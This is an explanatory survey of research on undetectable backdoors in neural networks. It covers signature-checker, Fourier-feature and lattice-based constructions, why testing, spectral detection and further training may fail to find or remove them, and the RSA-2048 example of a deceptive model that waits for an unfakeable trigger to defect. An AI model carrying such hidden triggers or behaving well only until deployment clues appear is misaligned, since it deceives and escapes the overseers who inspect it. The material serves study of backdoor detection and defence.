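| Trigger search | A model | An input that activates the backdoor |
| Runtime detection | A model and an input | A verdict on the input |

Inspectors often do static detection by trigger search. They look for a small change that makes a model misclassify many inputs, and flag the model if they find one. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), methods of this kind performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds of TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community. In one round on object detection, a team from Purdue University achieved an AUROC of 0.96. But the approach assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it can work less well when the trigger resembles patterns in ordinary data.

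Finding an input that works like a trigger does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Many honest classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs that they misclassify after a small, deliberately chosen change. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for one of the 2022 white-box constructions, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Because the backdoor is undetectable, this search must work about equally well on clean models. If it succeeded noticeably more often on backdoored models, running it would win the distinguishing game.

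Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor shows the same gap between the tasks for an inspector with unlimited computing power. The inspector could find the key by trying every candidate, but clean networks of this type almost always have input changes that work just as well, so finding one would reveal very little about the supplier. Bogdanov and colleagues' definition therefore separately requires that no efficient algorithm can find two inputs with nearly the same output. The 2022 definition of undetectability has no such requirement, so a backdoor can meet that definition without giving its owner any power that others lack.

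Someone who reads the weights of a model with a signature backdoor may find the signature-checker and can then use it to recognise triggers as they arrive, but still cannot feasibly produce a trigger.

In runtime detection, the inspector also has the input, which may contain the trigger. Christiano and colleagues note that the 2022 undetectability results do not cover this task. Anthropic's defection probes are runtime detectors, so a theorem about static detection would not rule out their success even if it applied to sleeper agents. But a probe that recognises triggers almost perfectly may not help an inspector who has the model but no triggered prompt to run through it.

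### What the definition leaves open

Every claim of undetectability depends on the reference distribution, the distribution of clean models that Train produces. In an extreme case, Train could add a signature-checker to every model and then delete the signing key. A dishonest supplier could run the same algorithm but keep the key. The honest and dishonest suppliers' models would have exactly the same distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have zero advantage in telling them apart. A customer who expected an ordinary network might still question why this one had a signature-checker.

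The proof in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) is similarly limited. It compares backdoored language models with clean ones that also contain scrambled circuits, so it doesn't show that a backdoored model would go unnoticed among ordinary language models, which have no such circuits. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee for pretrained image classifiers, but it is relative to copies of the clean model with random noise in their weights, not to freshly trained models.

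For a model that became deceptive through ordinary training, it isn't clear what the reference distribution should be. The definition compares the outputs of two algorithms, but ordinary training is a single algorithm that would sometimes return a deceptive model and sometimes not. One could compare the deceptive models with the others, but a proof would need a mathematical description of both groups, which nobody has.

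The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as n grows but doesn't specify how large n must be for the advantage to be small. For example, an advantage of 2^(−n/100) is negligible by the definition, yet it equals one half when n is 100. Finding out how detectable a backdoor is at a particular size requires analysing or testing models of that size.

Collins and colleagues built one of the 2022 white-box backdoors and ran standard statistical tests on it. They found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models in either the weights or the outputs. This is some evidence that the construction works at practical sizes, but standard statistical tests are a tiny sample of all efficient tests. By default, they drew the weights from an approximation of the distribution in the proof, so the theorem does not strictly apply to models built this way. They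 did not try to reproduce the argument that connects detection to lattice problems.

These arguments all rest on unproved assumptions, some stronger than others. The black-box result needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography would fail without them. One white-box result assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. This is fairly reassuring, because even a detector that worked only on average would lead to a quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of those problems. The other white-box result assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. If a fast algorithm were found for any of these problems, the corresponding proof would no longer show that the backdoor is undetectable, but the algorithm would not necessarily provide a way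 to detect it.

Bogdanov and colleagues show without any such assumption that their clean and backdoored models are statistically close. They use one only to show that people without the key cannot do what its owner can.

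## Backdoors whose trigger cannot be found by testing

An inspector with only black-box access has to look for a backdoor by trying inputs. This can work against the backdoors that researchers have trained into language models, because their triggers are imprecise. Cryptography makes it possible to build backdoors that only an exact match activates. Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple version that uses no cryptography, then use a digital signature to fix its weaknesses.

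### A checksum as the trigger

Take any trained network N whose input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture. A dishonest supplier divides the list into n blocks of roughly equal size and draws a secret pattern of n random bits, v₁ to vₙ, one for each block. The parity of a block is 1 if an odd number of its entries are zero or positive, and 0 otherwise. The backdoor fires only if

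parity of block i = vᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

The supplier adds a small circuit beside N that checks this condition. If any block fails to match, the enlarged network gives N's answer. If every block matches, the sign of one input entry that the supplier picked in advance determines the answer instead.

Here is an example with six numbers, three blocks and the secret pattern 1, 1, 0:

| Block | Entries | Parity | Secret bit |
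|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, −1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0, 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.3, −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Only block 2 doesn't match. Changing 0.7 to −0.7 leaves one positive entry in that block, so its parity becomes 1 and the backdoor fires. Each block needs at most one such change, and selecting the answer may take one more, so someone who knows the pattern can turn any input into a trigger by changing at most n + 1 entries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. With n = 128, the supplier would need to change at most 129 of them, fewer than one in a thousand.

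A tester who doesn't know the pattern can set off the backdoor only by chance. Whatever the input, each block's parity has a one-half chance of matching a randomly drawn secret bit, so the chance that all n match is 2^(−n). For n = 20, this is about one in a million, which is too risky for the supplier, since a tester who tried a million inputs with random signs would set off the backdoor with a probability of about 61%. For n = 128, even a trillion tests would set it off with a probability of only about 3 in 10^27. Goldwasser and colleagues have still larger values in mind, such as n = 2,048.

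A tester can't improve on these odds by searching cleverly, because an input that matches 127 of the 128 blocks gets exactly the answer that N would have given, just like an input that matches none. Microsoft's scanner could find backdoors with strings that only resembled the true trigger, but such strings don't activate this backdoor.

Anyone who can read the network can recognise the checksum backdoor and use it, because the circuit contains the secret pattern. Someone who has only a large collection of triggered inputs can work out the condition too. Each parity condition is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and all the triggered inputs satisfy the same n equations, so ordinary algebra can recover the equations from enough examples. In the bank example, loan applicants who pooled the altered applications they had bought could learn to alter their own without paying the dishonest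 supplier.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

With a checksum, anyone who knows how to recognise a trigger also knows how to make one. A digital signature scheme separates these abilities by using two keys. The owner of the signing key keeps it secret and uses it to turn a message into a signature, a string of bits that depends on the whole message. Anyone may have the verification key and use it to check whether a signature is valid for a given message. Software companies sign updates this way so that a customer's computer can check where an update came from without being able to produce a valid signature itself.

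Security requires that a forger have only a negligible chance of producing a valid pair of message and signature that the signer did not supply. This must hold even if the forger sees the verification key and obtains valid signatures on as many messages as an efficient algorithm can request.

To build the backdoor, the supplier treats every input to a classifier h as having three parts: a main part w, a single bit y and a stretch σ as long as a signature. In an ordinary input, all three hold ordinary data. The backdoored classifier h̃ works as follows:

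h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. Its holder sets y to choose the answer, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. The signature depends on the rest of the input, so nobody can copy it from one loan application to another the way they could copy a sticker from one stop sign to another.

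Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable (explained below). The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are enough to build secure signature schemes. The construction works for any classifier whose inputs are long enough to hold a signature. The supplier does not need the training data or have to retrain anything, because the signature-checker runs alongside the finished classifier.

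The argument for undetectability takes only a few steps. The classifiers h and h̃ give the same answer on every input that does not contain a valid signature, so a tester can tell them apart only by submitting an input that does contain one. Suppose some efficient tester managed this with a probability that was not negligible. Then a forger who had only the verification key could do the following:

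1. Train an ordinary classifier and attach the signature-checker to it.
2. Run the tester on the result and check every input that it submits.
3. Stop when one of these inputs contains a valid signature, and keep that signature.

The forger would then have a valid signature without ever having had the signing key, which contradicts the security of the scheme.

The same three steps would work even if the forger gave the tester the model's full description, because the model contains the verification key but not the signing key. Someone who reads every weight therefore still cannot efficiently find an input on which h̃ and h differ. The difficulty of forging signatures also explains why the backdoor does not reduce accuracy. If ordinary data contained valid signatures with any noticeable frequency, one could forge them by sampling that data.

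So a signature defeats trigger search even with white-box access. A checksum defeats it only with black-box access.

### Seeing triggers does not help anyone make them

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone produce new ones. Because an attacker might find ordinary adversarial examples without using the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues define this property by comparing an informed attacker with an uninformed one. Both have the model and try to find two nearby inputs that it classifies differently, but only the informed attacker can request the triggered version of any input. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient informed attacker, some efficient uninformed attacker succeeds almost as often.

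The definition requires the triggered input in the final pair to differ from all those the attacker received. Otherwise, an informed attacker could take a triggered input it had received, change it slightly so that the signature was no longer valid, and present the two as a new pair.

To prove non-replicability, Goldwasser and colleagues show how the uninformed attacker can imitate the informed one. The uninformed attacker generates its own signing and verification keys, puts the verification key into a copy of the model, and runs the informed attacker's method on the copy. Whenever the method needs a triggered input, the uninformed attacker can make one with its own signing key. The method's final answer cannot depend on a new valid signature, since producing one would be forgery, so it must be an ordinary adversarial example, which also works on the original model. Access to triggered inputs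 therefore gives the informed attacker no advantage.

The proof needs a strong form of signature security. Some schemes prevent forgers from signing new messages but let them turn one valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message. With such a scheme, a loan applicant could make a second triggered application from one the supplier had sold.

In the bank's case, non-replicability protects the supplier's business, because buyers can't learn to alter applications themselves, however many altered ones they collect. It also limits investigators: if the bank obtained a hundred altered applications, it would have clear evidence of a backdoor but still couldn't make another altered application for testing. By contrast, the white-box undetectable backdoors of 2022 are easy to copy, since one triggered input and its original reveal the key.

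Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* later combined signatures with obfuscation, but this does not settle the question for ordinary networks.

### What someone reading the network can find

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature-checker from someone who reads the model. They show that some signature schemes have checkers that fit into a network only four layers deep. They think such a checker would look more like part of a naturally trained network than an arbitrary checker would, but they could not prove that it would escape notice.

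*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) builds a signature backdoor for image classifiers. A neural network classifies the image, and a visibly separate circuit checks for a signature. The circuit can override the network's answer but does not change its weights, so ordinary performance stays the same. Someone who can only submit images has no feasible way to find the backdoor, but someone with the system's files could see the circuit and disconnect it.

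Finding such a signature-checking circuit would show that whoever holds the key can change the model's answers, but it wouldn't reveal their intent or prove that the supplier was dishonest. Ngo and colleagues also use these circuits to protect the owners of models. In one version, an owner can show that a suspected copy is their model by giving an auditor signed inputs that make it produce agreed answers. In another, the model gives correct answers only to users who supply a valid signature.

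In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They call a backdoor unelicitable if a defender cannot set it off before deployment, even with full access to the weights. A search for prompts that trigger it would then fail, whether run by people or by other models. A defender might still notice the mechanism that responds to the trigger. Draguns and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors are not completely undetectable to someone with white-box access, although they find them harder to detect than some earlier designs.

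A developer who has tried millions of prompts on a model and seen no bad behaviour may have good evidence about how the model will treat similar prompts, but has learned almost nothing about whether it contains a backdoor of this type. These backdoors are less of a problem for methods that examine the model's internals, although some of those methods also need a triggered input.

### Why further training may not remove the backdoor

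Further training may not remove a backdoor that a customer can't find. Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through ordinary safety training, but that was an experimental result, and more or different training might have removed them. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why further training often has no effect on signature backdoors.

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how much the loss (the model's error on the training data) would change if that weight changed slightly. Nobody without the signing key can put triggered inputs into the training data, and the signature-checker returns "invalid" on every other input. If the checker's final unit is a common type that outputs zero for all negative values, slightly changing the checker's weights does not change that result. The gradient for these weights is then zero, so training does not change them.

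Goldwasser and colleagues prove something more general. Any network N can be rewritten as a network N′ that computes the same function but that gradient descent cannot change, whatever loss the customer chooses. N′ is one layer deeper and roughly three times as large. It consists of three copies of N and a final unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs, which are each 0 or 1. The final unit outputs 1 if

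c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≥ 3/2,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the outputs of the copies.

To see why the gradient is zero, consider changing a single weight. If the weight belongs to one of the copies, the change can affect only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. If the weight belongs to the final unit, a moderate change has no effect either. The three copies always agree, so their sum is either 0 or 3, and moving the threshold from 3/2 to 1 or 2 would not alter the result. Since no single weight affects the output for any input x,

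∂N′(x)/∂wᵢ = 0 for every weight wᵢ,

and any loss that depends on the network's outputs has a gradient of zero as well. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, so every step leaves them exactly where they were.

The theorem is narrower than it may seem. The proof is about networks of perceptrons, units that output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The output of such a network changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero at almost every setting of the weights, even without the copies. The copies remove the exceptions and also protect the network against larger changes to any one weight. They don't protect it against every alteration. For example, random noise added to all the weights could disturb all three copies at once.

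A network that cannot learn would also arouse suspicion, because a customer who retrained the street-sign classifier on foreign signs would notice if its performance did not change. A signature-checker attached to an ordinary network is less conspicuous, because the rest of the network can still learn while the checker stays fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues left open to what extent the white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training.

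### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

Before anyone had built a signature backdoor, AI alignment researchers discussed triggers that testers cannot produce. Their concern was adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and training then penalises the model for that behaviour. If the adversary could find every such input, the trained model would always behave acceptably.

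Paul Christiano's counterexample, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses in detail, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published, but anyone given them can check them with one multiplication. A deceptive model could behave well unless its input contains these primes. An adversary testing the model could not trigger the bad behaviour without factoring RSA-2048, even if it understood exactly what the model was doing. But someone may publish the factors after deployment, and the model would then defect when it saw them.

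Like a signature, this trigger is easy to recognise and hard to produce, but no one needs to hold a secret key. The model would only have to know about a public puzzle, so the example is closer to deceptive alignment, which involves no outside attacker. The trigger is also easy to copy, because once the factors were public, anyone could use them on any input.

A deceptive model that waited for such a rare event might never get the chance to misbehave, since the factors might not appear while it was in use. *Relaxed adversarial training* mentions the date as a simpler clue that training has ended. A date is almost certain to arrive, but testers can easily fake one, as Anthropic did when it wrote 2024 in its sleeper agents' prompts. A deceptive model would do best with a clue that is common in deployment and infeasible to fake in tests, but it is unclear how often such clues exist.

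*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops Christiano's proposed answer, which is to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary only has to describe a bad input, rather than produce one. The description, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", is called a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is to turn up in deployment, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the risk. If the overseer estimates a 10% chance that the factors will turn up and a 90% chance that the model would then behave unacceptably, the estimated risk is 9%, which is too high to ignore even though nobody has seen the model misbehave.

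The overseer can make the second estimate without having the factors. It has to find the part of the model that tests for them and work out what the model would do if the test succeeded. This would be straightforward for a plain signature backdoor, because the signature-checker passes a single result, "valid" or "invalid", to the rest of the model. An inspector who had located the checker could force the result to be "valid" and watch what the model did with ordinary inputs, without forging a signature.

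The overseer only has to consider triggers that the model can detect, because no others could affect the model's behaviour. In the proposal, the overseer is an "amplified" version of the model, such as a person who can consult it, and so should be able to detect any trigger that the model can.

*Relaxed adversarial training* acknowledges that the approach has little chance of working without good tools for understanding the model's internals. The overseer starts out uncertain and approves a model only when it is confident that it would have detected any bad behaviour. A model that is hard to understand therefore fails, whether it is deceptive or honest. For the approach to work, some model must be understandable enough to pass and still perform about as well as models trained without the restriction, which the proposal identifies as its most critical condition.

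Forcing a belief on a model could also cause false alarms. An honest model might contain a part that predicts how a hostile program would act, and a clumsy intervention could make the model output that prediction. The method works best if the model represents "the trigger has occurred" in one identifiable place. Anthropic's sleeper agents come close to this, since the trigger's effect showed up clearly along a single direction in their activations. If the test for the trigger were spread through a deliberately scrambled circuit, the overseer might have no such place to intervene.

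## Backdoors hidden in a model's random weights

A signature backdoor adds a circuit to the model, and someone who reads the weights may find it. Goldwasser and colleagues hide their white-box undetectable backdoors in the random numbers that the training algorithm draws, without adding anything to the network.

### A network with an untrained first layer

Most training algorithms fill a network with random weights and then adjust all of them. Random Fourier features, a method Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, keeps the first layer's random weights fixed and trains only the last layer. Training therefore takes little computation, and with enough features the result comes close to that of a much more computationally intensive method for learning curved boundaries between classes.

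For each feature i, the algorithm draws a list gᵢ of weights, one for each number in the input x, from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. It also draws a random phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. The feature is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The classifier adds up its m features with final weights w₁ to wₘ and takes the sign:

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)).

Training chooses only the final weights.

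A cosine repeats when the quantity in the inner brackets grows by a whole number, and changes sign when it grows by a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. The dishonest supplier picks a secret list of numbers ω as the backdoor key, and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ · ω is very close to a half-integer. Adding the key to any input then gives

φᵢ(x + ω) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) + 2π gᵢ · ω) ≈ −φᵢ(x).

Here is an example with three features, the key (3, 0, 2), the input (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) and all phases set to zero:

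| Weights gᵢ | gᵢ · key | Feature before | Feature after adding the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −1.1, 0.8) | 2.5 | −0.59 | 0.59 |
| (−0.9, 0.4, 0.6) | −1.5 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| (0.5, 0.2, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.68 | −0.68 |

Since every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, whatever final weights training produces. The backdoor would still work even if the supplier trained the last layer with a method designed to resist adversarial examples.

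The products gᵢ · ω are only close to half-integers, so each feature flips with a small error. These errors could matter for an input whose weighted sum is almost zero. The proof therefore assumes that the sum always stays a minimum distance from zero, and makes the errors too small to add up to that distance.

A customer who repeated the training with the supplier's random numbers would get exactly the same model. Repeating the training would rule out the backdoor only if the customer had assurance that the numbers were honestly drawn.

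The key can be small compared with the input. For an input of 10,000 numbers, for example, it can change 100 of them and have a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 20. The same key works on every input. Collins and colleagues point out that if an attacker used it repeatedly, a log of inputs could show the same change in many otherwise unrelated submissions, even if the model itself looked clean.

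### Continuous Learning With Errors

Anyone who knows the key can recognise the backdoored weights at once by multiplying each gᵢ by it. The claim that nobody else can recognise them rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE).

The older problem behind it, Learning With Errors, is to find a secret list of whole numbers from many equations that are all slightly wrong. Each equation gives a random list of numbers and the product of that list with the secret, with a small error added to the product. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Without the errors, one could find the secret by elimination, subtracting equations from one another until each unknown stands alone. But each subtraction also combines the errors, which soon become large enough to hide the answer.

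CLWE uses Gaussian numbers instead of whole ones. Each sample is a pair (y, z), in which y is a list of Gaussian numbers and

z = (y · ω + e) mod 1,

where e is a small random error and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. If y · ω + e is 7.38, then z is 0.38. The problem is to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is simply a random number between 0 and 1.

This problem connects to the backdoor through a filter that takes a collection of pairs and keeps only the lists y whose z is very close to one half. If the pairs came from CLWE, each remaining y has a product with ω close to a half-integer, as the backdoor requires. If z was random, it was independent of y, so the remaining lists are ordinary Gaussian ones. Someone who could distinguish backdoored weights from honest ones could therefore solve CLWE by filtering the pairs and testing the lists that remain.

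CLWE is in turn connected to lattices, which are regular grids of points made by adding whole-number multiples of fixed vectors. Finding the shortest step from one point to another is easy in two dimensions but can be extremely hard in hundreds, because the vectors that describe the grid may be very long and nearly parallel. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a 2021 proof by Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and others that an efficient method for solving CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest steps in any lattice. Collins and colleagues describe a later proof that starts from ordinary Learning With Errors and does not need a quantum computer.

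An efficient detector for this backdoor would therefore also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. This protects the backdoor only if the key is long enough, and spread over enough inputs, to make the corresponding lattice problem hard.

### Why spectral detectors fail

Spectral backdoor detectors look for a direction in which a set of vectors varies unusually. Principal component analysis, which picked out the trigger in Anthropic's sleeper agents, works this way. The weights of the Fourier-feature backdoor also have a special direction, that of the key, but they don't vary unusually along it.

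Along the key's direction, the lists gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, so cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has length 20, the layers are 1/20 apart. The weights have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the lists span more than a hundred layers. Dividing a bell curve into such fine slices hardly changes its mean or variance, so a spectral detector measures a variance of 1 along the key's direction, as it would in any other.

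Trying one direction after another and looking for layers doesn't work either, because the layers blur unless the guess is nearly exact. For a key of length 20, a guess one degree off leaves about 9% of the periodic signal, and a guess three degrees off leaves less than a billionth. In a space of 100 dimensions, almost every guess is far more than three degrees off, and nothing indicates which direction would be closer.

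This explains why particular methods fail, while the connection to lattices applies to every efficient method. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a third kind of evidence, which does not depend on lattices. Earlier researchers had proved that algorithms using only statistical averages need an infeasible number of steps to solve closely related problems.

### A variant based on sparse PCA

The other white-box construction of 2022 hides a direction in which the weights vary slightly more than in others. It uses ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer again has random Gaussian weights, and the network answers "yes" if the average output of its units exceeds a threshold. The dishonest supplier draws weights whose variance is 1 in most directions but 1 + θ in a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Finding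 this direction is the problem of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA.

The supplier activates the backdoor by adding a multiple of the secret direction to the input, which makes the weighted sums vary more from unit to unit. Since a ReLU keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero, the average output rises, so this version of the backdoor can only turn a "no" into a "yes".

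Unlike the Fourier-feature weights, these weights do have an unusual variance, but a spectral detector may still miss it. If there are as many units as inputs, the measured variance of honest weights ranges from about 0 to about 4 depending on the direction, so a direction with a true variance of 1.5 doesn't stand out. Given unlimited time, an inspector who knew that the direction involves only a few inputs could search for it by trying every combination of inputs. To argue that efficient inspectors would fail, Goldwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier result that anyone who could efficiently tell such weights from honest ones could also efficiently detect a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. They assume that detecting such a group efficiently is infeasible.

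They present this variant as an illustration and did not try to optimise it. A small calculation shows how little its key can add over a random direction. For an input of length 1 and θ = 0.5, the average output is about 0.40. Adding a step of length 3 in the secret direction raises it to about 1.52, but an equally long step in a random direction raises it to about 1.26, because the input is now longer. If the threshold were 1, both steps would turn a "no" into a "yes", and anyone could take the random step without the key.

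### How much the key is worth

A backdoor can be undetectable without being much use to its owner. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this usefulness with backdoor strength, which compares what the key holder can do with the best that anyone else can efficiently do. A strength above 1 means that the key holder can do something no one else efficiently can. They report that anyone can efficiently outdo the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor without the key, so its strength is below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

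This seems to contradict the claim by Goldwasser and colleagues that their backdoor needs far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. Their comparison uses a general result that random inputs with d numbers usually lie within about √d of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. Some classifiers, including this one, are much more fragile than that.

To see why, suppose an input moves a distance r in a random direction. The correlation between its old and new features is about

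exp(−2π²r²).

For r = 0.5, this is less than 1%. The features after such a step are almost unrelated to those before it, so the classifier's answer is about as likely to change as to stay the same. The key in the example with 10,000 inputs has length 20, 40 times as long as this step. Someone without the key could probably change the answer by trying a few random steps of length 0.5.

Collins and colleagues' implementation of September 2026 gives some experimental support for this. They built the Fourier-feature backdoor with inputs of 64 numbers, a key that changed 10 of them, and 1,200 features. The real key changed 86.9% of the classifier's answers, while a randomly chosen fake key changed 48.9%. As Collins and colleagues say, this gap is evidence that the backdoor responds specifically to its key. But it also means that a single random change, presumably of about the same size as the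 key, works nearly half the time. If attempts were independent, five would change a given answer about 97% of the time.

Someone who has the key knows in advance that the same change will work on almost any input on the first try. This reliability could still be useful to a loan applicant who can apply only once and cannot test changes on the bank's classifier.

According to the theorem, the rate should be much closer to 100% than 86.9%. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to how far they had allowed the products gᵢ · ω to deviate from half-integers. In the proof, the combined error of all m features is at most √m times the allowed deviation. With 1,200 features and an allowed deviation of 0.1, this bound is about 3.5, which is too large to guarantee anything. When they reduced the allowed deviation to 0.001, the bound fell to about 0.035, and the real key changed at least 99.8% of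 answers, while the fake key still changed about half.

The backdoor had no visible effect on ordinary performance. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. Collins and colleagues also varied the share of the inputs that the key changed, from about 8% to 50%. They expected the backdoor to become easier to detect as this share grew, but their statistical tests showed no such trend.

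These tests provide only weak evidence of undetectability. The tests on the weights measured the distribution of individual weights and the spectrum. The layered structure leaves both almost unchanged even in small models, so these tests would probably have found nothing whether or not the lattice problem was hard. Collins and colleagues also ran the tests on pairs of clean models and again found no differences. This suggests that the tests rarely raise false alarms, but not that they would detect a real backdoor.

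The models were also far too small for cryptographic security. No key changed more than 40 inputs, and computers routinely solve lattice problems in 40 dimensions. Collins and colleagues say their results do not show that these sizes are cryptographically meaningful. Their main finding is that the construction can be built with ordinary scientific software, so a lack of specialised tools would not stop someone from using it.

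### A backdoor in deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues wanted a backdoor with a provable strength above 1 in networks with many layers. Their networks take n whole numbers as input, such as the brightness values of pixels. The first layer multiplies them by an m × n random Gaussian matrix A, where m is smaller than n, and training never changes A. Training can change the later layers in any way that doesn't make them stretch or shrink distances too much.

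The supplier chooses a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws the rows of A so that each row's product with z is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

Changing x to x + z barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers cannot magnify this small difference very much. The two inputs therefore collide, meaning the network gives them almost the same output.

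Finding z by trying all 2ⁿ possible lists would prove little, because honest matrices almost always contain such lists too. A row's product with a given list is typically about √n in size. The chance that it is smaller than κ√n, for some small number κ, is roughly κ, so the chance that all m rows have such small products is roughly κᵐ. With 2ⁿ lists to choose from, an honest matrix contains about

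2ⁿ × κᵐ

suitable ones on average, which is more than one if κ is larger than 2^(−n/m). The supplier keeps κ just above this limit. An honest matrix then very probably has a list as good as the supplier's, but nobody knows which it is.

The supplier's method still leaves a slight statistical trace. It produces matrices with many suitable lists somewhat too often, because such a matrix can arise from any of those lists. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of suitable lists varies little between honest matrices when n is much larger than m. The total variation distance, which is the greatest advantage any inspector could have, is therefore at most about √(m/n).

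The proof that others cannot find collisions depends on the restrictions on the later layers. If a later layer discarded information, anyone could look for two inputs that differed only in what it discarded. If no later layer discards information, every collision must occur in the first layer, and finding one there would solve a lattice problem. But the restrictions rule out the ordinary ReLU, which turns all negative values into zero, and later layers with fewer outputs than inputs. An image classifier usually needs a layer with fewer outputs than inputs to reduce its many features to a few categories.

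Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on a network that produces embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar images close together. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using these embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In one example, they used the key to change a picture of an ankle boot. The changed picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than a different ankle boot's was.

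With such a collision, the key holder can change an input without changing the output, but cannot choose the output. This could produce a false match in a system that compares embeddings to decide whether two images match, but it would not get a rejected loan approved or make a model write insecure code.

The changed inputs are also "distant" only in a technical sense. Adding z to a 784-pixel picture moves it a distance of 28 but changes each pixel by one brightness level out of 256. To make the change visible, Bogdanov and colleagues multiplied the key by a larger number, which multiplies the small difference in the first layer's output by the same amount.

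They also suggest an honest use for the backdoor. A developer could prove that it had trained a network by revealing z, and anyone could check the claim by comparing the network's outputs for z and for an input of all zeros.

### The theorem at particular sizes

For this backdoor, strength has an exact meaning. It is the smallest difference in output that someone without the key can efficiently achieve between two inputs, divided by the largest difference between any input and the version that the key produces. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of the later layers, the theorem guarantees a strength of at least

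2^(n/m) / √(nm).

The following table compares this guarantee with the limit on the inspector's advantage, again without constants and logarithms.

| Inputs n | Rows m | Guaranteed strength | √(m/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10²⁸ | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10²⁷ | 0.10 |

The top row is the size of the Fashion-MNIST network. A guaranteed strength below 1 is no guarantee, and a limit of 0.57 would allow an inspector to do much better than guessing. These are only bounds, so the backdoor may still be strong and hard to detect at this size, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. Bogdanov and colleagues call the demonstration a proof of concept and leave the exact total variation distance at such sizes to later work.

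The theorem is impressive when the first layer compresses its input heavily. Lowering the limit to 0.10 requires n to be 100 times m, which makes the strength extremely large. For pictures of 784 pixels, the first layer would have to reduce each picture to about eight numbers, which would probably discard much of what an embedding needs.

The later layers weaken the guarantee further. Bogdanov and colleagues use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. This number is usually 0.01, so each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100. A single layer can reduce the 32 in the second row to 0.32. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, ten such layers still leave a strength of about 10⁷, if the trained weights themselves distort distances very little.

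Bogdanov and colleagues also report a strength of roughly 10⁹, measured on single matrices with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30 rather than on the Fashion-MNIST network. They planted a key in each matrix and then used other algorithms to look for competing solutions. The key made the matrix's output 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best of these algorithms could. A well-known lattice algorithm called LLL can recover a key that makes the output too small, because such a key stands out from all other solutions. In tests with n up to 50, LLL failed as long as the output was not too small.

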